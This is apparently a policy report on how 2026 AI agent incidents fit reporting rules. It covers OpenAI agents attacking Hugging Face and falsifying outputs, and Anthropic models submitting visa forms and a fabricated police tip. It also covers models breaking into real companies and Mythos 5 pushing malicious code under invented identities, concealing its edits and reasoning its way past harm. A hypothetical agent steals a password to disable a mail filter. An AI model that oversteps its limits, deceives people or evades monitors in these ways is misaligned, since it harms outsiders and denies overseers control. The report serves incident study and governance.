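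It is unclear whether any of the deception worked. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of falsified outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, though all of them were small and obvious trials. SB 53 refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls, so a failed attempt may be enough. The law gives no guidance on attempts to subvert a control that did not exist, like the scorer's supposed check on transcripts.

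The condition about evaluations is easier to satisfy. The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill against assigned targets, not to test whether agents would falsify their records, let alone attack another company. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, and nothing in the August reports weakens that view.

They considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and its costs were limited. The statute supports reporting somewhat more than this suggests. Its list of conduct through which a catastrophic risk may arise includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The July attack involved both, so the remaining doubt is about scale. The clause also requires evidence of increased risk, which can exist without any damage.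 A regulator could quote OpenAI's own report, which says the agents' abilities represent "a critical shift in the security landscape".

The argument that the incident was reportable under SB 53 is thus stronger than it was in July, though still far from certain. Fischer and Presta judged at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the law's standard. Timing is also a problem, because SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. METR published its evidence of deception on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, and the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must file the report that would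 prompt that investigation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will not change this when they take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, so reports will come sooner, but there won't be many more of them. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require reports to include little more than the date of the event and a brief summary.

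Arnold and Llerena propose instead to base reporting on how much governments would learn about the risks from an event. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a developer would not have to establish either one first. An unexpected display of hacking ability or a failure of containment would also qualify. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack and probably the wiki takeover. This would produce more reports, many of them trivial. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by keeping most reports short, allowing more time for less urgent ones and requiring detailed disclosures only in the most serious cases.

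### Enforcement in Brussels

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to TNW, it can also fine companies that supply incomplete information or refuse to take corrective measures.

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on the German website (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). He would not say when it had arrived, but he said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the AI Office must obtain access to models, run independent evaluations and require companies to reduce the risks,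 instead of relying on what they report about themselves (*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026).

Accounts of what happened next differ. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and had opened an investigation. But the press reported on 6 December that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was still preparing formal probes. The "investigation" is therefore best understood as a preliminary inquiry. The Commission has not yet formally found that either event was a serious incident.

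The Commission may never need to rule on whether OpenAI had to report the incident. If it asks OpenAI for information and receives an incomplete answer, it can fine the company for that alone. That case would be easier to win than one about the meaning of "serious harm to property" or the limits of the research exemption. But there would still be no ruling on whether developers have to tell anyone when their agents escape from a test.

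## Twenty visa applications and the US definition of a control incident

In October 2026 the White House told AI developers that reporting incidents was "not optional". One of Anthropic's models had prompted this by submitting 20 visa applications to the US State Department during testing, a much smaller incident than the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, three federal agencies published a definition of a "control incident" that seems to fit the visa applications well, but some of Anthropic's other cases less well.

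### What Anthropic disclosed

The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer's (2026) opinion article for Tech Policy Press, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Anyone can use the form, so the model did not have to break in.

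Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and contacted the department on 8 October. The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several other cases without naming the organisations involved. Some models had used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises two more of the cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it "without paying the fee".

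The police tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it visited a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

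Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This explains the visa applications well but not the tip, because nothing had blocked Haiku. For the tip, Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

The company responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It says its new tools blocked all the described cases in its tests.

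### Access to outside organisations

Anthropic rated all these cases much less severe than some it had disclosed over the summer. After OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

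The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued the attack.

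In the second, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry for Python code. The package was available to anyone for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to get further into the company's systems. The model had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

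In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic argued in July that these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). In the terms used here, that made them accidents. By September it had changed its account. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and identifies two recurring faults in the models. Anthropic calls these "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

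Both accounts can be true, since the faulty connection made the attacks possible and the models' reasoning determined how far they went. But a registry that had coded the July report would have recorded a badly configured test and had no reason to check again in September. So far, the evidence for both accounts comes mainly from Anthropic, which has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

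### The White House demand

The State Department's official described a form that a model should not have submitted, but the White House used stronger language. In a statement to Curi and colleagues on 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally requires intent to deceive. If the visa model was trying to finish an exercise and nobody at Anthropic wanted real applications, calling the incident "fraudulent" describes an accident as misuse.

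The leaders told all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and to remedy any harm. They called this "a critical national security obligation". Curi and colleagues describe it as a change from an approach that was at least nominally voluntary. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. But the statement cited no law and named no penalty, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

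It also did not define an incident or specify when "immediately" starts. The starting point matters for the police tip, which Haiku submitted on 18 July and Anthropic found on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, although a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The delay was therefore nine or ten days from discovery. The police counted from the event and called a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. If a deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring could meet it simply by discovering few incidents.

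The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

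### From two categories in May to one definition in October

Federal staff had been working on incident categories for some months. The administration's AI Action Plan had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the job of bringing AI into the practices of incident response teams. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, proposed two categories, depending on whether the AI system is the object or the subject of the event.

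The first, "AI under attack", covers cases where an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. It also includes prompt injection. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from an AI system's use or failure when nobody has compromised its security.

The second category includes events as different as a criminal using a model to help build a bioweapon, a state running hacking operations through several accounts, a chatbot inventing facts, and a model gaming its task to get a better score. Investigators would look for a culprit in the first two cases and a defect in the others. The working definition also required harm, and Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might limit this to harm in areas such as national security and public safety. The visa applications caused so little harm that they might not have met the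 definition.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a narrower category in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls them the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

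Under the guidance, an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the task or to keep the agent under human oversight.

### The definition, element by element

The guidance sets no threshold for "significant". It says that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the organisation, but leaves severity scores to future work. Until then, it recommends that each organisation set its own criteria. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still count the same behaviour differently.

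An action is **uninstructed** if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This is the first of the four questions used throughout this report to separate the labels, and it excludes ordinary misuse. The test concerns the action, so an agent can faithfully pursue its operator's goal and still cause a control incident by how it does so.

Limits can be explicit or implicit. An explicit limit might be a written ban or a blocked network connection. An implicit limit is one that the operator never spelled out but that is clear from the task. If only explicit limits counted, a company could keep events from being classed as incidents by writing very short instructions.

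Under the US definition, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". This is the largest difference from the EU's definition of a serious incident and most of California's categories, which depend on harm. OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident when they took administrator control of an internal package server in early July, several days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes models that used configuration errors in their test environments without compromising anything outside, and some of those cases might also qualify.

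An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or information. An event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The guidance mentions agents that move physical machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without authorisation.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the visa model had found the live form and filled it in, but the test had ended before it submitted the form, that would be a near miss. The category is narrower than its name suggests, since many events that an airline would call near misses because nobody was hurt are control incidents under the US definition.

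The NSA's own announcement describes a control incident differently, as a significant action by an agent that affects the real world and that the user did not intend (NSA, 2026). This seems to require an outside effect, which the guidance does not. It also replaces the operator's limits with the user's intentions. A company that relied on the announcement would leave out an agent that only disabled its own monitoring, which the guidance includes, and might include an agent that a hacker had taken over, which the guidance leaves out.

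### Hijacked and backdoored agents

In a footnote, the agencies class an agent's action as instructed if it results from a malicious prompt injection or from a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model. (A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model and usually triggered by a secret phrase or signal.) Such an action is therefore "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident.

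This follows from the definition, since the attacker is an adversarial source who directed the agent. It also agrees with the May proposal, which put prompt injection under attacks on AI. Hoefer defends the distinction by arguing that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary by itself may produce similar headlines but are very different events. A hijacked agent is also evidence about the model's security, because it shows that outsiders can steer the model, whereas an agent that nobody steered shows something about the model's propensity.

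The operator, though, can find it hard to tell the difference. In both cases the agent did something the operator had forbidden, and several of the same precautions would have helped, such as giving the agent access to fewer systems and restricting its network connections to an approved list. An operator also cannot "reliably direct" a hijacked agent, so the same event could be loss of control under the EU's code of practice but not a control incident in the United States. Anyone comparing EU and US totals would need to know how many of the agents were hijacked.

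American reporting should still include hijacked agents, because the system that Michael is building should also cover hacks and jailbreaks. But the events in those reports will partly overlap with the agencies' control incidents, and nobody has published rules for combining the two.

### Visa forms, police tip and break-ins

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look "a lot like" a control incident, and the definition supports this. The operator assigned a practice form, so the model had no instruction to submit the real one, and the choice implied that it should not send anything to the government. Submitting the form also closely resembles the guidance's example of unauthorised contact with outsiders. The only doubt is whether the applications were "significant". One incomplete application that nobody processed would be trivial, but 20 over three months show that the behaviour was not a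 fluke.

The 20 visa applications were probably not a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, since no system was compromised. But NIST's existing definition of the term also includes violations of law or of acceptable-use policies. If the false applications violated either, they could count as both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

| Element | Visa applications | Police tip | Access to organisations |
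|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Arguable; repeated, but nobody processed them | Arguable; went to spam | Yes |
| Uninstructed | Yes | Doubtful; the model was to invent and perform tasks | Partly; told to attack, but not to attack real companies |
| Limit | Implied by the practice form | Implicit; no ban on submitting forms | Implied by the simulation |
| Outside party (not required) | State Department | Philadelphia police | Several organisations |
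| Control incident? | Probably | Borderline | Probably |

The police tip is harder to classify because Haiku's instructions let it choose its own tasks. They prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but Anthropic concedes that they "did not rule out form submissions", so submitting a form was arguably part of the job. Anthropic did not ask Haiku to invent a witness, but a person who told an employee to perform example tasks on random websites would bear much of the blame for what followed.

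The best argument for calling the tip a control incident is that any operator would expect an agent not to give false information to the police. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it lists the tip among forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". The argument for calling it an accident is straightforward, because the instructions were careless, the internet connection was live and there was no intention to deceive anyone.

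In the capture-the-flag exercises, Anthropic told the models to break into computers and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. It maintains that attacking an external system was in line with the assigned task. The models were meant to stay inside the simulation, but they did not know that they could reach systems outside it. Opus 4.7 knowingly acted outside the simulation for at least part of each run, while the research model stopped when it noticed. The definition does not consider what an agent believed, so both cases could count as control incidents, though anyone studying propensity would want to separate them.

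### Proving that nobody gave the order

An investigator can show that an action was uninstructed only by ruling out every possible source of instructions. The operator's instructions are easy to check, but an agent may also have read hundreds of web pages, files and messages from other agents, any of which could contain an attacker's hidden text. A backdoor leaves even less evidence, because the instruction is in the model's weights and the transcript may show only an innocent-looking phrase followed by strange behaviour.

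The definition also doesn't account for training, because it distinguishes only between actions that somebody directed and actions that nobody did. Nobody directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but their training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. A report that recorded only that the attack was uninstructed would omit the most useful fact for preventing another attack like it.

Most of the evidence also belongs to the company under investigation. The guidance recommends that companies preserve evidence and work with outside auditors, but they don't have to follow it. US Representative Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about the summer incidents, asking whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone noticed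 unusual traffic before 23 July.

Even a cooperative company can miss incidents. Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident. The company noticed them only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. In that search, the company looked for signs of internet access to identify unauthorised entry. Searching everything the agents had read for hidden instructions would be a different and probably larger job.

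A company may prefer to blame an attacker, since a hijacked agent makes the company look like a victim, while a person who secretly ordered an attack would prefer to say that the agent acted alone. Scott Shambaugh could not rule out such a secret order in the case of MJ Rathbun. In many cases, "unknown" would be a more honest answer than either "instructed" or "uninstructed".

### Limits that nobody wrote down

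Implicit limits are necessary, but people tend to discover them after something has gone wrong. Before July, few engineers would have thought to tell a model not to invent evidence in a murder case. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that instructions clearly state a task's scope and any restrictions. As companies write down more of their limits, fewer cases should depend on implicit ones.

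One test of whether a limit existed is whether the operator would have refused permission if the agent had asked. By this test, the visa applications, the police tip and the attacks on real companies all crossed a limit. The other test is whether the agent had good reason to know about the limit. Mythos 5 had some reason to know, since it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong. Opus 4.7 had found a real company, but according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, an older Claude model assumed that such an attack was authorised because it could reach the company from the test network.

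The first test is better for deciding whether an incident happened, because it does not require working out what the model was thinking, while the second is better for judging what the incident shows about the model. The first test's weakness is that the operator answers it after the incident, when the operator may have a reason to say that it would have allowed a harmless shortcut or forbidden an embarrassing one.

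Some of Anthropic's cases involved limits that other people had set. The state agency charged a fee for its data, and the university was responsible for the server on which Mythos Preview ran commands. The definition covers only limits "imposed by the operator", so these cases count if Anthropic implicitly required its models to respect other people's rules, which it probably did. An operator that did not care about such rules could argue that its agent had broken none of the operator's limits, even though the agency or the university would have the same complaint.

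The definition also fails to account for ordinary users. It treats an action as uninstructed if it did not come from the operator or an adversarial source. An employee who innocently asks an agent for something the company forbids is neither of these, so a literal reading would make the agent's compliance a control incident, even though a person asked for exactly what happened.

### An agent that goes further than its attacker asked

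In a hypothetical case, a company's AI purchasing agent reads suppliers' websites. An attacker hides an instruction on one of them for any AI agent to email its company's price list to a certain address. The agent tries, but the company's mail filter blocks the message. The agent then finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to turn off the filter and sends the list.

The email was instructed, so under the footnote it is not a control incident, but nobody told the agent to steal a password or disable a filter. One could argue that the attacker, by asking for a result, implicitly asked for whatever it took to get it. By the same argument, the visa model's submission of the real form was also instructed, because Anthropic had asked for a completed form and submitting the real one was a way to complete the exercise when the practice copy failed. Hardly anything an agent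 does in pursuit of its task would then count as uninstructed, and the definition would cover little.

Judging each action separately, whoever set the goal, is more consistent. The hidden text is then an attack on an AI system, and the disabled filter is a control incident that the attack triggered. The footnote allows this, because it says only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause". But it does not cover cases with two causes where neither is plainly primary. An official limited to one label would probably choose the attack, since it came first and someone can be blamed for it. The company would then warn its staff about malicious websites and might never investigate why its agent so readily used somebody else's password.

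Two linked records would avoid this, but they would need a rule against counting the event twice and logs detailed enough to show which actions the attacker had asked for. Even with such logs, that would be less clear if the attacker had written "use any means necessary".

### What NIST left for later

At the beginning of November, NIST published Internal Report (IR) 8621 on its May workshop, in which more than 400 people took part. According to NIST's bulletin announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The May slides listed only misuse and malfunction. The added term allows for cases in which an agent does something unwanted even though nobody misused it and it did not exactly malfunction, but it does not show how to tell an unintended action from a malfunction.

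The future work listed in the bulletin includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. NIST also lists sharing information about incidents, monitoring, and collecting evidence. Any finding that an action was uninstructed depends on the monitoring and evidence.

The October guidance also postponed severity scores, which already exist outside government. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US think tank IST, places three of the summer's incidents, including one in a British government test, at Level 2 on its own scale of loss-of-control risk. A federal scale could define "significant" and settle whether 20 unprocessed visa applications qualify.

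NIST still has to clarify how responsibilities are divided among the companies that develop models, those that deploy them and the people who use them. With the purchasing agent, the developer trained a model that followed instructions on a stranger's website, the company that deployed it let it read a shared folder, and an employee left a password in that folder. The October definition would help all three describe what the agent did, but each could still reasonably expect somebody else to file the report.

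## A British government test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, an AI agent run by a government body attacked outsiders, as agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic had before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models can hack when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI investigated the incident and later replayed it in simulation, so the evidence on whether the test or the model was at fault is better than in most cases.

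### Three days on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report*, from 4 August, describes a capture-the-flag exercise in a simulated network. Staff ran it 122 times with seven models. They deliberately gave the agents internet access for downloading tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

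In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent phishing emails to developers, according to The Record. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being alert.

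Nobody had told the agent to target outsiders, which rules out misuse. It is less clear whether the agent crossed a limit. The task named the networks to attack and put a few systems inside the test environment off limits, but AISI had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend. The limit was implicit, as it was for Anthropic's visa forms, and the attack would probably count as a control incident under the US definition.

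The case for loss of control is weaker because staff could still stop the agents, and ended every run within an hour of the first security alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and nobody was watching the runs live. US Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said the findings made it more urgent to pass the bill, according to Forkast. In this incident, though, staff could easily switch the agents off once they knew about the behaviour.

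### The case for a faulty test

AISI wanted to measure offensive skill, and the agents showed it. Their standing instructions encouraged them to keep trying if a first approach failed. On this reading, the attack was an accident, because the agents used the skill being tested on the wrong target. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, because the test deliberately allowed internet access, whereas in the summer incidents that Anthropic disclosed, access had been left open by mistake.

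AISI's test also contained mistakes. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI's agents had also been working on unsolvable tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's first public comment treated the incident mainly as a testing problem. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely.

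AISI also had some warning. On 21 July, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the same day. On 23 July, Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Forkast, though it did not disclose its own incidents until 30 July. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

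But the set-up doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because in some runs it attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI's summary does not give the number of these runs, which would help in choosing a label.

The models also behaved differently from one another under similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. If an open connection and a hard task were enough to cause such attacks, the attacks should have been spread more evenly across the models.

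Part of the difference between the models could be skill, because a less capable model might have had the same tendency but failed to create a working account. The nine runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine in 43 (21%) is therefore a poor estimate of how often a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would attack somebody.

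The propensity reading rests mainly on what the agent did to the maintainer. An agent can attack the wrong computer by misreading an address, but this one studied a person, invented acquaintances for them and covered its tracks when challenged. The strongest counterargument is that Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". If it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, deceiving that character was part of the task. Whether the propensity reading holds therefore depends largely on whether the agent attacked because of this belief or only used it as an excuse.

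### Changing the test and changing the model

As in Anthropic's own incidents, the test and the model may both be at fault. One way to separate their effects is to change one and keep the other the same. If the same model stops attacking once the set-up is corrected, the test was probably the main cause. If a different model does not attack outsiders in the same set-up, something about the first model also contributed. The model's behaviour in ordinary use is a third kind of evidence, which no test can supply.

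Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made both changes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind AISI's October findings. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from that point and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, that the agent was on the live internet or that the attack would not help it find the flag. One indicated that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

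Each model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model. In separate trials, they gave a model the same summary but asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

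On average, it took about four of the clarifications for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary with a heading that instructed the agent not to attack. The section also told the agent to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

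This last result supports both readings. An explicit written ban, which the July test lacked, stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so AISI might have prevented most of the trouble with a few sentences. But a responsible operator should not have to forbid every kind of harm in advance. Mythos 5 usually obeyed the ban, but the facts that made the ban necessary had no visible effect on its behavior. That is a fault in the model, which better network controls would contain but not fix.

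Some features of the design could have inflated the attack rate. "Continuing" includes preparing, attempting or completing an attack. The replays also began after the model had chosen its victim, and the summary still listed the attack among its next steps. They therefore measured whether the model would abandon a plan rather than how often it would adopt one. The clarifications were in the summary, whereas an operator would normally state such limits in the instructions.

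### Excuses that point one way

An agent that attacks a person it can correctly identify as real might disregard the harm, or it might never consider the harm unless somebody asks. The replays give some support to the second explanation. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which an agent attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question about harm draws the agent's attention to it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent could have made the same judgement in the middle of the task.

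Inattention does not easily explain the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and searched the models' answers for them. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would be just as likely to have that file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, a mistake it had also made in one of Anthropic's own incidents. All the invalid arguments the researchers found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

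The researchers repeated their questions after every turn, and Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, reviewed the results of the agent's actions and judged that they counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and for it in only one.

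Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue its task. The errors all ran in the same direction, which a more capable model's skill at constructing clever arguments would not explain. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they relied on false conclusions. They concede that their evidence is indirect, because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

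If they are right, the model's apparent belief that the maintainer was simulated is a weak defence, like an employee's sincere but convenient belief that a customer won't mind. Such a belief also makes harmful actions harder to detect, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning sees a description of a harmless exercise. Anthropic had found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its summer incidents for that reason.

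### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

The replays concern one attack on one maintainer. To find out how often models start such attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. The table compares those results with the replays and lists the main reason each model gave when it did not go through with an attack.

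| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios | Main stated reason for not proceeding | In replays, often attacked despite saying it would harm a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Left out of the main comparison |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Yes |
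| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | No; it did not attack |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Yes |

The spread from 0% to 60% is the best evidence that the models differ in propensity, since they all had the same scenarios. It also shows that Mythos 5's behaviour in July was not a one-off caused by a badly configured exercise. Six of the eight models, from two developers, tried to deliver an attack at least once.

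However, a low rate can have different causes. GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks, but the obstacles it mentioned were mostly practical, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for reasoning before using all its turns in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% rate could be too low.

Mythos 5.1 is the most puzzling case. It almost never began an attack on an outsider, yet in the replays it frequently continued one that was already under way. Agents may give more weight to a plan in their own notes than to a new idea. If so, an operator that lets agents inherit unfinished plans could turn a rare mistake into a lasting one, even with a model that has a low propensity to start attacks. The gap between models' words and actions also depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models: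 Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Both experiments used hacking challenges with the developers' filters off, so they don't cover ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to other tasks. AISI said in August that such conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work without the filters built into Fable 5, the version on general release. The lack of filters in the test is therefore normal for those partners.

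### Models that recognise the test

The rate fell from 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. This could reflect better alignment or better detection of alignment tests, since a model that recognises such a test may behave well because of it. In their reasoning, the newer models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

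XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about what explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit alignment. Based on the transcripts, they also think Opus 5.5's suspicion that it was being tested may partly explain why it did not attack in the replays. The evidence that Mythos 5 had a harmful propensity is therefore stronger than the evidence that its successors lack one.

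The figures could also be too high, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. This makes its 32% figure hard to interpret, although the attacks were still outside its assigned task.

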